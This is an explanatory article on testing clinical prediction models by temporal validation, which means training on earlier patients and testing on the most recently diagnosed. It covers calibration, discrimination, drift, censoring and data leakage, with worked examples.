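# Temporal validation of clinical prediction models: testing on the most recently diagnosed patients

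## Clinical prediction models and how they are tested

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates a patient's risk of a medical outcome, such as death or the return of a cancer, from what doctors know about that patient. Temporal validation is one way of testing such a model before it goes into use. Researchers train the model on patients from one period, then compare its predictions with what happened to patients from a later period. If they divide the patients by date of diagnosis, the test simulates a hospital starting to use the model on the dividing date.

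Moons, Altman and colleagues (2015), in *Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis*, divide prediction models into diagnostic models, which give the probability that a patient has a disease now, and prognostic models, which give the probability that something will happen within a stated period. That period may be a few hours for complications after an operation or ten years for heart disease. A prognostic model's predictions take as long to check as the period they cover, and this delay causes much of the difficulty of testing on recent patients.

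Researchers have developed more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, more than 300 for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19, according to counts cited in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024). Very few are in routine use, partly because of small samples and incomplete reporting, and often because nobody has tested the model fairly on the kind of patients it is for.

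### A model of cancer survival

PREDICT, a model for women with early breast cancer, estimates a woman's probability of being alive five years on, using details such as her age and the size of her tumour. Many survival models of this sort share a mathematical form, Cox regression, which Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, set out. The risk that a patient has the event by time *t* is

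risk(*t*) = 1 − *S*₀(*t*)^exp(*β*₁*X*₁ + *β*₂*X*₂ + …)

Here *S*₀(*t*) is the baseline survival, the probability that a patient whose predictors all equal zero reaches time *t* without the event. The *X*s are the patient's predictor values and the *β*s are the model's weights for them. Suppose baseline survival at five years is 0.80 and one woman's weighted sum is 0.7. Since exp(0.7) is about 2, her chance of survival is 0.80 squared, or 0.64, and her risk of death is about 36%, compared with 20% for the baseline patient.

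The baseline and the weights both come from the training data, but either can go out of date without the other. If treatment improves for everybody, the old baseline makes the model overstate every woman's risk, though it may still rank the women correctly.

### Four imaginary patients

Suppose a hospital has records of breast cancer patients up to 31 December 2025, and a model estimated at diagnosis each woman's risk of dying within five years.

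| Patient | Diagnosis | Last known state | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | March 2014 | Died June 2016 | 60% |
| Beth | May 2015 | Alive December 2025 | 20% |
| Clara | January 2017 | Moved abroad January 2019 | 30% |
| Dora | July 2023 | Alive December 2025 | 40% |

Prediction and follow-up both start at diagnosis, so the date of diagnosis is each woman's index date. The prediction covers the five years after that date, a period called the prediction horizon, and the event is death. Anna died two years and three months after diagnosis. Beth was still alive at five years, so the hospital knows her outcome too.

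The hospital does not know the outcome for Clara or Dora. Statisticians call this censoring, which means that observation of a patient ended before anyone had seen the event. Clara's record stops because she left the country. Dora's stops only because the records reached their last date, the data cutoff. This is called administrative censoring. Her potential follow-up, the time from her index date to the data cutoff, is two and a half years, and the hospital cannot have a full five-year outcome for her until July 2028 unless she dies sooner. Most recently diagnosed patients are in Dora's position, and a temporal validation puts these patients in the test set.

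Once the outcomes are known, testers first check discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients who have the event above those who do not. Anna died within five years and Beth did not, so the model ranked that pair correctly if it gave Anna the higher risk, which it did. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also known as the C statistic), which is the proportion of such pairs that the model ranks correctly. The C-index does the same for the time until an event, using every pair in which the records show who had the event first. It can use Anna and Dora, because Dora has already lived longer after diagnosis than Anna did, but it can't use Anna and Clara, because Clara's records stop at two years and don't show which of them died first. On both measures, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Statisticians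 have developed adapted versions for heavily censored data.

Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the observed frequency of events. If a model gives each of 100 women a 20% risk of dying within five years, about 20 should die in that time. Testers plot predicted against observed risk and often report two numbers, which Collins and colleagues define. Calibration-in-the-large compares the average prediction with the overall frequency of events. The calibration slope is ideally 1 and falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients.

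A model can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. In *Prognosis and prognostic research*, Altman, Vergouwe and colleagues (2009) give the example of EuroSCORE, a model of death after heart surgery built with data from eight European countries. Yap and colleagues applied it to a group of Australian patients, who were older than the European ones (41% were over 70, against 27%) and more likely to have had a recent heart attack. Even so, in three risk groups only half as many died as the model predicted, though it still ranked the patients well. Differences between the health systems may explain the gap, but Altman and colleagues also note that EuroSCORE used data from 1995 and might no longer fit surgical practice even in Europe.

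Errors of that size can change treatment. Altman and colleagues imagine a clinician who does not treat patients with at least a 90% chance of surviving five years. Suppose a model predicts a 16% risk of death for a patient whose true risk is 8%. The clinician would treat this patient because the predicted chance of survival is 84%, even though the true chance is 92%. A model with an excellent AUC could still make this error.

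### The main tests

The easiest way to test a model is on the same patients used to train it. The result, called apparent performance, is usually too optimistic because a model fitted to a small dataset learns chance patterns in that dataset along with real ones, which is known as overfitting. Collins and colleagues measured the effect with data from CRASH-2, a trial with 20,207 trauma patients, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days. They fitted a model to samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients, 500 times at each size, using four real predictors, such as age and blood pressure, and ten variables unrelated to the outcome. A model fitted to all the data had an AUC of 0.815, while the apparent AUC in small samples ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

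In a random split, researchers assign patients to a training set and a test set by chance, regardless of date. This is a less demanding test than many readers think. In the CRASH-2 data, splitting a small dataset 70:30 produced overfitted models with low and erratic test results. With a very large dataset, the test result hardly differed from the apparent performance, so the split added little information. Researchers can also repeat the split until they get a result they like. A random split is poorly suited to testing whether a model works for later patients, because both sets contain the same years and treatments. If a model depends on some habit of care from 2015, the test set will include patients from 2015 too, and the test will not reveal the dependence.

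Cross-validation and bootstrapping make better use of the same data. In cross-validation, researchers divide the patients into groups, usually five or ten, train a model on all but one group, test it on the group they left out, and repeat until they have left out each group once. In bootstrapping, they draw patients at random, with replacement, to form a sample as large as the original dataset. They build a model on this sample and record how much better it performs there than on the original data. After about 500 rounds, they subtract the average difference from the apparent performance of the model built on the original data. In the CRASH-2 experiment, the bootstrap gave estimates closer to the large-sample value than the random split did. But cross-validation and bootstrapping both mix patients from all years, as a random split does.

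In temporal validation, researchers either train a model on patients from before a chosen date and test it on patients from after that date, or test a finished model on patients who arrived later. Altman and colleagues describe a roughly temporal validation of a French model that predicts death after bowel surgery. Its developers used data from 1,421 patients at 81 centres in 2002 and reduced the prediction to a count of four risk factors. They then tested the count on 1,049 patients from 41 centres in 2004. Mortality rose with the count much as before, but in one category the observed and predicted risks were quite different. Altman and colleagues use this case to show how hard it is to judge whether a model has passed such a test.

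Validation at another site tests whether a model works for patients in a different hospital or country. Riley and colleagues give the example of a model of five-year breast cancer recurrence, based on 1,546 patients in Rotterdam, which they apply to 686 patients from a German study group. Researchers with data from many places can hold out each place in turn. The team behind the ISARIC 4C model, which predicts deterioration in adults with covid-19, did this with 74,944 patients from nine regions of the UK. They trained on eight regions and tested on the ninth, repeating this for each region, and the AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77. However, a test at another site need not involve later patients. The German test would still count as external validation if those patients had all fallen ill in the same years as the Dutch ones, or earlier.

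In prospective testing, researchers finalize the model and then collect data on new patients. Riley and colleagues observe that this makes good data easier to get but takes more time and money. Testing a model that predicts five-year outcomes takes at least five years, and by then the hospital may have changed its treatments. In silent deployment, a hospital runs the model on current patients without showing clinicians the output. All of these designs measure accuracy. To learn whether a model improves care, researchers need an impact study, which compares patients whose doctors use the model with patients whose doctors do not, ideally with random assignment.

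### Where temporal validation belongs

Methodologists have not fully agreed on whether temporal validation is internal or external. Internal validation uses the data from which the model was developed, and external validation uses other patients. Altman and colleagues place temporal validation between the two. The later patients' data were not used to develop the model, so the test is "external in time", but these patients came to the same centres, where doctors and laboratories probably worked in much the same way. The test therefore shows little about how the model would perform elsewhere.

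TRIPOD, a 2015 guideline for reporting prediction models, consists of a short statement and a long companion paper. The statement, *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* (Collins, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), lists testing on patients from a later period as one form of external validation, "temporal or narrow". In the companion paper, Moons and colleagues separate random splits (type 2a) from splits by time or place (type 2b). They rate type 2b as the stronger design because the two groups can differ by more than chance, and they describe it as arguably external validation, or something between internal and external.

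The current guidelines are less specific about time. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaced the 2015 checklist with one that also covers machine learning. Neither the 27 items of the new checklist nor its glossary has an entry for temporal validation. The glossary defines internal validation as evaluation on the same population that the model came from, with a train-test split as one example. This doesn't settle how to classify a split by time, because temporal validation is supposed to find out whether the patients of 2025 belong to the same population as those of 2015. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for judging the quality of prediction studies and their risk of bias, is more definite. It recognises apparent performance, internal validation and external validation, and counts "some form of splitting" of the development dataset as internal.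 Read literally, this makes a split by diagnosis date internal validation, like a random split, while a test of the finished model on patients who arrived afterwards is external.

The literal reading has some merit, because researchers who hold the whole dataset from the start can try several split dates and report the one that suits them, which they cannot do with patients who have yet to fall ill. Some methodologists go further and advise against splitting by date at all while a model is under development. But the literal reading also obscures a difference that the 2015 classes made clear, which is that a split by date, unlike a random split, can reveal a change in patients or care.

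The details of a study are more useful to its readers than the label. The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) has authors report when they began and stopped enrolling patients, when follow-up ended, what prediction horizon they used, how and why they divided the data, and how they handled censoring. With those facts, a hospital can work out how recent the test patients were and how long they were followed. The hospital still has to judge whether a model that does well on the latest patients in the records will do well on the patients it sees next year.

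## Why recently diagnosed patients can stand in for future patients

A hospital can't test a model on next year's patients, so any test before use has to rely on past patients. The reason to use the most recently diagnosed ones is that they were diagnosed after the training patients, just as next year's patients will be diagnosed after everyone now in the records.

In an invented example, a hospital has records of cancer patients diagnosed from 2016 to 2025, the same number each year, and wants a model to predict death within 90 days of diagnosis for use in 2026 and 2027. Because 90 days is short, the hospital knows nearly every outcome, and incomplete follow-up doesn't affect the example. Mortality was 20% in 2016 and has fallen by half a percentage point every year since because of improvements in care that the model's predictors don't capture. The model's average prediction therefore equals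 the average mortality of its training years.

A random split draws both training and test patients from all ten years. Mortality averages about 17.75% in both groups, so the researchers find no error in the average prediction. They have correctly measured performance across 2016 to 2025, but only for years included in the training data. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) call such splits "time-agnostic" in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*.

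Suppose the researchers instead split the data at 1 January 2024. Mortality averaged 18.25% in the training years, 2016 to 2023, and 15.75% among the test patients of 2024 and 2025, so they find that the model overstates risk by 2.5 percentage points. The hospital then trains a model on all ten years and uses it in 2026 and 2027, when mortality is 14.75%, and this model overstates risk by 3 points. The split by date came within half a point of this error, which the random split missed entirely. The half-point difference arises because the final training set covers ten years instead of eight, so there is a longer average gap between the training patients and the patients the model is used on. If the hospital had trained the final model on only the latest eight years, the error would have been exactly 2.5 points.

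The estimate was good because mortality kept falling at the same pace. In general, temporal validation assumes that the change from the training period to the test period resembles the change from the data cutoff to the time of use. A random split makes the stronger assumption that nothing changes. If that holds, both tests are right on average, though the split by date is somewhat less precise. Only the split by date reveals the old trend if it continues. Zhou and colleagues likewise write only that past shifts "may to some extent repeat in the future".

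Some shifts begin only after the existing records end, so testing on recent patients can't reveal them. If a new drug in 2026 cut mortality in the example to 10%, the model would overstate risk by 7.75 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues cite research by Nestor and colleagues that found a sudden fall in the AUC of models predicting death in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records, when the record system changed in 2008. Training a model on patients up to 2005 and testing it on those from 2006 and 2007 would have given no warning of this. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) point out in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that using a model can also cause a shift. If doctors successfully treat patients with high predicted risks, fewer of them die, and the predictions become too high. Records from before the model came into use don't contain this effect.

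### How recent the test patients should be

The latest patients probably resemble future patients most closely, but there are fewer of them. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, put this trade-off into mathematics. They take a fixed model and a measure that averages a score over patients, such as the squared difference between predicted risk and outcome. (The AUC compares pairs of patients, so their result does not directly cover it.) To estimate the model's average score now, a tester uses patients from the *k* most recent periods. The error of the estimate is at most the sum of two parts: the drift in the true score over those periods, and the sampling uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of patients. If the true score moves by no more than Δ from one period to the next, and each period supplies one patient, the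 bound is roughly

(*k* − 1)Δ + 1/√*k*

A longer window of recent patients increases the error from drift and reduces the error from sampling. The best window is about Δ^(−2/3) patients, where Δ is the drift per patient. With Δ = 0.001, that is 100 patients, and each type of error is about 0.1. If drift is eight times as fast, the best window shrinks to 25 patients and each type of error rises to about 0.2.

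Nobody knows Δ in practice, so Han and colleagues compare the average from each window with the averages from all shorter windows, and count a difference as drift only where it exceeds the combined sampling uncertainty of the two averages. They choose the window with the smallest sum of estimated drift and uncertainty, and prove that this choice is nearly as good as one made with full knowledge of the drift.

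The bound is for a model's performance in the present, but a hospital wants to know how the model will perform later. If that is *g* periods away, the bound grows by *g*Δ, and no choice of test patients can remove this increase.

### What changes over time

Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, distinguish three kinds of shift, which are easiest to see in a model with one predictor *x*:

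log-odds of the event = *α* + *βx*

The mix of patients can change, which alters how common each value of *x* is. The baseline risk can change, which alters *α*. The link between predictor and outcome can change, which alters *β*. Van Calster and colleagues add that measurement can change too, so the same patient may get a different recorded value of *x* because a hospital has bought a new scanner or adopted a new definition.

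These shifts affect discrimination and calibration differently. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death for patients with small tumours and a 50% risk for patients with large tumours. In the training period, half the patients had large tumours, and both predictions matched the observed death rates exactly. The table shows the calculations for a later period in which one thing has changed.

| Change in the later period | Average predicted risk | Observed deaths | AUC |
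|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 0.74 |
| Patient mix: only 10% have large tumours | 14% | 14% | 0.65 |
| Baseline risk: the odds of death halve for everyone | 30% | 19% | 0.73 |
| Link: a new drug cuts the risk with a large tumour to 20% | 30% | 15% | 0.60 |
| Measurement: a new scanner records one in five small tumours as large | 34% | 30% | 0.69 |

When only the patient mix changes, each prediction remains correct but the AUC falls sharply, because most of the later patients have the same predicted risk and the model has less basis for telling them apart. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the fall was due to the new patients being more alike.

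Van Amsterdam (2024) proves a general version of this in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*. Calibration depends on how often the event happens among patients with given predictor values, while discrimination depends on how the predictor values are distributed among patients with and without the event. In prognosis, the predictors usually cause the outcome or at least precede it, as tumour size precedes death. A change in patient mix then doesn't change the risk at given predictor values, so a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated, though its AUC may rise or fall. In diagnosis, the predictors are often effects of the disease, as chest pain is of a heart attack. A change in how common the disease is then disturbs the calibration but doesn't change the AUC.

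Van Amsterdam tested this on 1,170 validations of 342 cardiovascular models. The relative change in AUC between the original study and later validations varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. But only 11 of the models were diagnostic, the data contained no usable figures on calibration, and many real models mix causes with effects. The theorem also requires a model that is right for every kind of patient. If the model is wrong for large tumours, its average error will change with the number of large tumours. A shift in a cause the model omits can also worsen its calibration.

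Van Amsterdam argues that if a model's discrimination and calibration both stay the same in a temporal validation, the earlier and later patients probably did not differ meaningfully. For a prognostic model, a changed AUC with steady calibration is better evidence of robustness, because the patients changed and the predicted risks still matched outcomes.

A change in baseline risk has the opposite effect to a change in patient mix. If the odds of death halve for everyone, a risk of 20% (odds of 0.25) becomes 11% (odds of 0.125), and a risk of 60% becomes 43%. The model's predictions are then all too high, but they still rank patients in the same order, so the AUC barely changes. EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model that overstated deaths in Australia, also overstated them in Britain and Ireland. Van Calster and colleagues report the results for 317,292 operations there from 2001 to 2011. Over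 that period, the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. The average prediction rose partly because surgeons were operating on older patients, so the patient mix was becoming riskier while baseline risk fell.

In *Validation of prediction models*, Austin, van Klaveren and colleagues (2017) found a milder case among 14,857 heart failure patients in Ontario. The proportion who died within a year hardly changed, from 32.5% in 1999–2001 to 31.5% in 2004–2005. But after adjustment for the model's 11 predictors, the odds of death were 11% lower in the later period. The later patients were evidently somewhat sicker on arrival, which hid part of the improvement.

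Austin and colleagues also checked whether the link between each predictor and death had changed. They found no clear change for ten of the 11 predictors. The exception was liver cirrhosis, which roughly tripled the odds of death in the first period but raised them by only 12% in the second. With 11 tests, one difference with *P* = 0.03 could easily be due to chance. A real change of this kind is the hardest to repair, because it can worsen both ranking and calibration, and lowering every prediction by the same amount does not restore the ranking.

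A random split can mislead most badly about the effects of measurement. Van Calster and colleagues describe a deep learning model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78 in a random test set. When the researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, pain and other personal details, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, hardly better than chance. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from which scanner had taken the X-ray. The random test set could not reveal this because it contained the same scanners as the training set. A split by date could reveal it, but only if the hospital had replaced a scanner or changed its ordering habits between the two periods.

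### One split is one draw

Splitting patient records at one date gives researchers only one example of how time affected their model. The result might have been different if they had run the test five years earlier, or if the test period had not included an epidemic. The usual confidence interval does not account for this uncertainty.

*Incremental Predictive Value of Post-Baseline Surgery and the Impact of Temporal Coding*, a study of infective endocarditis (an infection of the heart's lining), trained a mortality model on patients diagnosed from 2008 to 2017 and tested it on those diagnosed from 2018 to 2026. To calculate the interval around their calibration results, the researchers resampled both groups 2,000 times and refitted the model each time. This is more thorough than resampling only the test patients because it includes the uncertainty in the model itself. But every resample of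 the later group still reflects medical care from 2018 to 2026. In Han and colleagues' terms, the interval covers sampling uncertainty but not drift.

The confidence interval from one period's test can greatly understate the uncertainty about the next period. In *Validation in prediction research*, Steyerberg simulated tests of a model whose true AUC was 0.8. With 500 events, 95% of the results fell between 0.78 and 0.82, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.01. If the true AUC also varied independently from one period to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference between this period's test result and next period's true AUC would have a variance of 0.01² + 0.02² + 0.02² = 0.0009, and so a standard deviation of 0.03. The approximate 95% range for next period's true AUC would then be ±0.06 around the test result, three times as wide as the confidence interval. Testing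 more patients would reduce only the 0.01² term.

To measure how much a model's performance varies between periods, researchers need data from several periods, just as they need several hospitals for the more familiar calculation of variation between hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model of death from covid-19 that other researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval, the range to expect in a new group, ran from 0.63 to 0.87. An equivalent interval for a new year would need results from many past years, which few datasets have.

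Some recent studies test a model on more than one set of later patients. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), a study of deaths in intensive care, used patients from 2008 to 2016 for all training and adjustment, then tested the model separately on 6,142 stays from 2017–2019 and 4,753 from 2020–2022. *A Domain-Structured Ensemble Framework for Perioperative Outcome Prediction* (2026) moved the split date of a surgical dataset between 2016 and 2019, which produced four test sets. Moving the date shows whether the result depends on one arbitrary choice, but the four sets share their latest patients, so they provide far less evidence than four independent sets would.

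Zhou and colleagues go further by simulating deployment at every date in the dataset. At each date, they train a model on the data available so far, then test it on every later period. They look beyond the first year because hospitals often use a risk score for many years without updating it. They do not average the results into one number, since an average could hide a sudden failure.

Results from a single test period are also hard to interpret, because several things may have changed together. In *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of forecasting clinical assessments, the later test patients differed so much from the training patients that the result measured robustness to a large change in patient mix, not to "elapsed time alone". *Temporal Validation Changes the Apparent Public-Health Utility of Under-Five Mortality Prediction* (2026) found, using surveys from Bangladesh,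 that whether a random split overestimates or underestimates later performance can depend on the years involved.

### The objection to splitting by date

Collins and colleagues advise against temporal validation while a model is under development, because they consider neither choice of training period satisfactory. If researchers train on the older patients, the model may not reflect current patients or current care. Their example is surgery, where more patients now survive because techniques have improved. If researchers train on the newer patients and test on the older ones, they learn only how accurate the model would have been in the past.

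Collins and colleagues also object that a split by date wastes data, because it shrinks the training and test sets just as a random split does. It also prevents researchers from studying the effect of time during development, because a model trained only on the earlier period cannot include later changes. Collins and colleagues would instead train on all the data, check the model by bootstrapping or cross-validation, and leave external validation to later studies with new patients. To keep a model current, they suggest continual updating or temporal recalibration, which re-estimates the baseline risk from the most recent patients. If researchers must split the data, they should do it once, with enough patients in both sets.

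Others share this view. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, lists temporal validation as a weak form of validation and reports that the guidance discourages data splitting. Steyerberg illustrates the waste with a leukaemia study that trained a model on 44 patients and tested it on ten. Three of the ten relapsed, and the model separated them perfectly from the other seven. In simulations of that test, a mediocre model with a true AUC of 0.7 achieved perfect separation 6% of the time and did worse than chance 15% of the time. Steyerberg recommends at least 100 events, and preferably more. The objection is right for a dataset whose newest patients have had 20 events between them, because that is too few for a useful temporal validation.

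This objection is weaker for larger datasets. Nobody has to train on the new patients and test on the old, so half of the dilemma disappears. The other half also occurs in deployment, because a model is always used on patients diagnosed after those it was trained on. Researchers can measure how much that matters by training on older data and testing on newer data, but not by bootstrapping. In the example of falling mortality, bootstrapping would have found no error in the average prediction, just as the random split found none. Collins and colleagues concede that it is useful to know whether performance is deteriorating over the study period. Steyerberg's criticism is of random splitting, and for large datasets Steyerberg recommends measuring how performance varies between settings. A time period is a kind of setting.

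### Testing the procedure, then refitting

Researchers can avoid most of the waste of holding out the newest patients by testing one model and delivering another. They first fix a procedure that covers every step from the data to the finished model, including how to choose predictors and handle missing values. They apply it to the earlier patients and test the result on the later ones. Then they apply the same procedure to all patients, including the newest, and deliver that model.

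*Comparison of methods for predicting COVID-19-related death in the general population* used a similar approach with OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing English health records. It built 16 models on all its data, holding none back for testing, then refitted each one without the last 28 days and tested it on those days. It also refitted the models without each of seven regions in turn. The test by date did not completely separate the patients, since people who survived the earlier period appeared again in the test with updated information.

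The drawback is that the delivered model is itself untested, because the test result comes from a model fitted to fewer patients, without the most recently diagnosed ones. Bootstrapping has a similar limitation, and Collins and colleagues describe it as evaluating the model-building process rather than a specific model. But the difference between the tested and delivered models is larger after a split by date, because their training data come from different periods as well as different samples. The refitted model should usually be the better one. Elayan and colleagues simulated 2,592 scenarios in which researchers had some data from the target population and some related data, such as records from another time, and adding the related data generally improved the models. It is not certain to help, though. Where the link between predictors and outcome had shifted, correcting only the intercept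 (*α* in the formula above) worked poorly. And if researchers change the procedure after seeing the test result, that result no longer applies to the model they deliver.

Collins and colleagues prefer internal-external cross-validation for data from several hospitals or regions. Leaving out one year at a time instead of one region would use all the data and give a result for every year, but only the test on the final year would imitate deployment. When researchers leave out 2020, for example, the training set still contains 2019 and 2021, so the model only has to fill a gap between known years. Averaging the results also hides the error in the final year. In the mortality example, the model overstates the risk in 2025 by 2.5 points when 2025 is left out and understates the risk in 2016 by 2.5 points when 2016 is left out, and the errors across all ten years average exactly zero. Researchers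 who want several test results should train only on the years before each test year, as Zhou and colleagues do, and accept that the first few models will have little data.

Austin and colleagues offer a way to study changes over time without reserving any patients for testing. They fit one model to all the patients, with a term for the period and terms that let each predictor's effect differ between periods. These terms let them separate the fall in baseline risk from the predictor effects, which were largely stable. But the method gives no overall measure of performance such as an AUC, and they present it as a complement to validation. A term for 2004–2005 also doesn't give the baseline risk for 2010, so using the method for future patients requires the same assumption about continuing trends as a split by date.

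The delivered model itself can be tested only on patients diagnosed after the data cutoff. Collins and colleagues want periodic checks because they expect models to deteriorate, and *All models are local* (2023) proposes replacing external validation with recurrent validation at each site that uses a model. Until the later patients' outcomes are known, a hospital has to rely on how the earlier model performed on the most recent patients in its records.

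## How to build a split by diagnosis date

The earlier model's performance is a fair guide only if researchers gave that model nothing a hospital would have lacked on the split date, which plays the part of the day of deployment. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the prediction horizon, the data cutoff and the split date.
2. Assign each patient once, to training or to testing, by date of diagnosis.
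3. Remove from the training data every outcome and predictor recorded after the split date.
4. Fit everything that learns from data on the training patients only. This includes imputation (filling in missing values), scaling, feature selection and decision thresholds.
5. Freeze the model and run it once on the test patients.

The third step is easy to overlook, because a research dataset usually arrives with each patient's latest outcome already filled in.

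### Horizon, data cutoff and split date

The horizon comes first because it depends on the decision the model will inform, and it limits how recent the test patients can be. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs*, propose that for an *n*-year prediction the data should extend at least *n* years past the latest index date. If *τ* is the data cutoff and *D* is a patient's index date, then

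*τ* − (latest *D*) ≥ *n*

A hospital with records up to 31 December 2025 can fully check five-year survival predictions only for patients diagnosed by the end of 2020. The test would exclude a patient diagnosed in July 2023. To include that patient, researchers can wait until 2028, predict two-year survival instead, or use accuracy measures that allow for incomplete follow-up.

*Dynamic evolution of readmission risk factors across short-, medium-, and long-term horizons*, a study of patients with type 2 diabetes, tested its models on 2,007 patients admitted between January and July 2024, but only for readmission within 30 and 60 days. These patients had not completed a year of follow-up, so the study tested its 365-day model only on a random split of earlier patients.

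A later split date leaves fewer patients for the test but gives a model closer to the one the hospital will eventually use. In *A local outpatient practice-level prediction model for short-term psychiatric emergency presentation*, Havlik, Tyrrell and colleagues (2026) predicted emergency visits within 30 days for patients of a psychiatry practice in Montana. They dated each patient by the first contact with any health service in a statewide database and split the data at the 90th percentile of those dates, 5 June 2023. This gave 11,463 training patients and 1,739 test patients. However, choosing a percentile doesn't control how many events fall in the test set. Only 68 test patients had an emergency visit, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUC ran from 0.75 to 0.91. Counting the events after each candidate date, before fitting any model, would show whether the test set is large enough.

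### Outcomes as known on the split date

Suppose the hospital chooses 1 January 2018 as its split date. Anna, Beth and Clara go into the training set, along with a fourth woman, Ella.

| Patient | Diagnosis | Known at the data cutoff | Known on the split date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | March 2014 | Died June 2016 | Died June 2016 |
| Beth | May 2015 | Alive December 2025 | Alive, over 2½ years of follow-up |
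| Clara | January 2017 | Moved abroad January 2019 | Alive, about 1 year of follow-up |
| Ella | October 2016 | Died April 2019 | Alive, over 1 year of follow-up |

Ella died more than a year after the split date of 1 January 2018. Someone building a model that day would not have known about her death, so her training record must end on that date and list her as alive.

When the training data include deaths after the cutoff date among women diagnosed before it, the model learns from the test period. If a new drug came into use in 2018 and halved the death rate among all women with the disease, for example, women diagnosed in 2016 would benefit as well as those diagnosed later. A model trained on their full five-year outcomes would give lower risk estimates and would seem to have predicted the drug's effect in advance. The size of the error depends on the prediction horizon and on how fast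 care is changing.

Ending the training records on the split date also makes the tested model more like the delivered one. When the hospital refits the model on all its patients, the most recently diagnosed will have incomplete follow-up. If every training patient had five full years of follow-up, the tested model would have an advantage the delivered model lacks.

A survival model such as Cox regression can use Beth, Clara and Ella as censored patients. A model that predicts yes or no needs a known outcome for each patient. Among women diagnosed in the five years before 1 January 2018, only those who have died by then have a known five-year outcome. If researchers keep these women and drop the living, every recent patient in the training set will have died. They should instead train only on women diagnosed by the start of 2013, which leaves a five-year gap between the last training diagnosis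 and the first test diagnosis.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) applies the same rule to a model for homelessness services. For a model dated 1 January 2019, the last 12-month outcome period in the training data ended on that day. To get more examples without using later events, the researchers added earlier 12-month periods, stepping back three months at a time to January 2013.

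Some time-ordered tests train on outcomes that were not yet known at the split date. Zhou and colleagues divided patients in an American cancer registry by year of diagnosis and predicted whether they would be alive five years later. As they describe the design, a model with a simulated deployment date in 2005 would train on patients diagnosed up to 2005, whose five-year outcomes could not be fully known until 2010. Such a test can still detect differences between patients diagnosed in different years, but no hospital could have built the model on the stated date. The problem is slight in Havlik and colleagues' study. The last training predictions date from 4 June 2023, so their 30-day outcomes could extend a month past the split date, but the test predictions began only in December.

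Strictly, an outcome is known only once it has been recorded. If a woman died in December 2017 but her death was not entered in the registry until March 2018, a model built on 1 January 2018 would have been trained on data that listed her as alive. Where a dataset gives only the date of death, researchers can allow for the usual reporting delay by ending the training follow-up a few months before the split date.

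### Predictors and preprocessing

Every predictor value must have been available by the patient's own index date, in both the training and test sets. Filtering records by date doesn't guarantee this, because some fields have no date, some change later, and some have a date that marks something other than when the value became available.

*Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* describes a model that predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. An earlier version also used the total length of the intensive care stay, which nobody knows until discharge. Longer stays went with higher mortality, so this gave the model information from after the time of prediction. The researchers corrected this error and also excluded diagnosis codes, which have no timestamp in that database and which staff typically assign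 at discharge.

Fields that change later are harder to spot. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), which studied forecasts of whether phase 3 cancer trials would be completed, retrieved every past version of 2,366 registry entries. It rebuilt each entry as first registered and as it stood just before the outcome. The first version gives the planned number of participants, but a later version may give the actual number, which could reveal that the trial stopped early. A cancer record has the same problem if staff overwrite the tumour stage after surgery. Removing rows dated after diagnosis would not restore the original stage, so researchers need the record's history.

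The third kind of error affected a comparison in *When Copying Is Hard to Beat*, which forecast the next day's entries on an intensive care questionnaire. Each form described the 24 hours up to 14:00, so it was timestamped 14:00 whatever time the doctor filled it in. The usual measurement window ended six hours before the target form's timestamp, so it covered much of the day the form described. With that window, the best model slightly outperformed a simple rule on one measure of accuracy. When the researchers ended the window at the previous form's timestamp, they could no longer establish any advantage on that measure.

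*When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), an education research paper on predicting student outcomes, guards against such errors by removing records dated after the prediction time from every data source before joining any tables. Its software then records the latest timestamp used for each group of predictors and stops if any is later than the prediction time. The order matters because a total such as "number of admissions" may include later admissions if it is computed before those records are removed.

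*bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for detecting leakage, points out that preprocessing can leak information too. If researchers fill in missing blood test results with the average over all patients, and a laboratory changed its method after the split date, the average reflects a change that had not yet happened when the training patients were diagnosed. Feature selection carries a greater risk. If researchers pick the ten predictors most strongly related to death among all patients, they pick some because those predictors happened to work in the test set.

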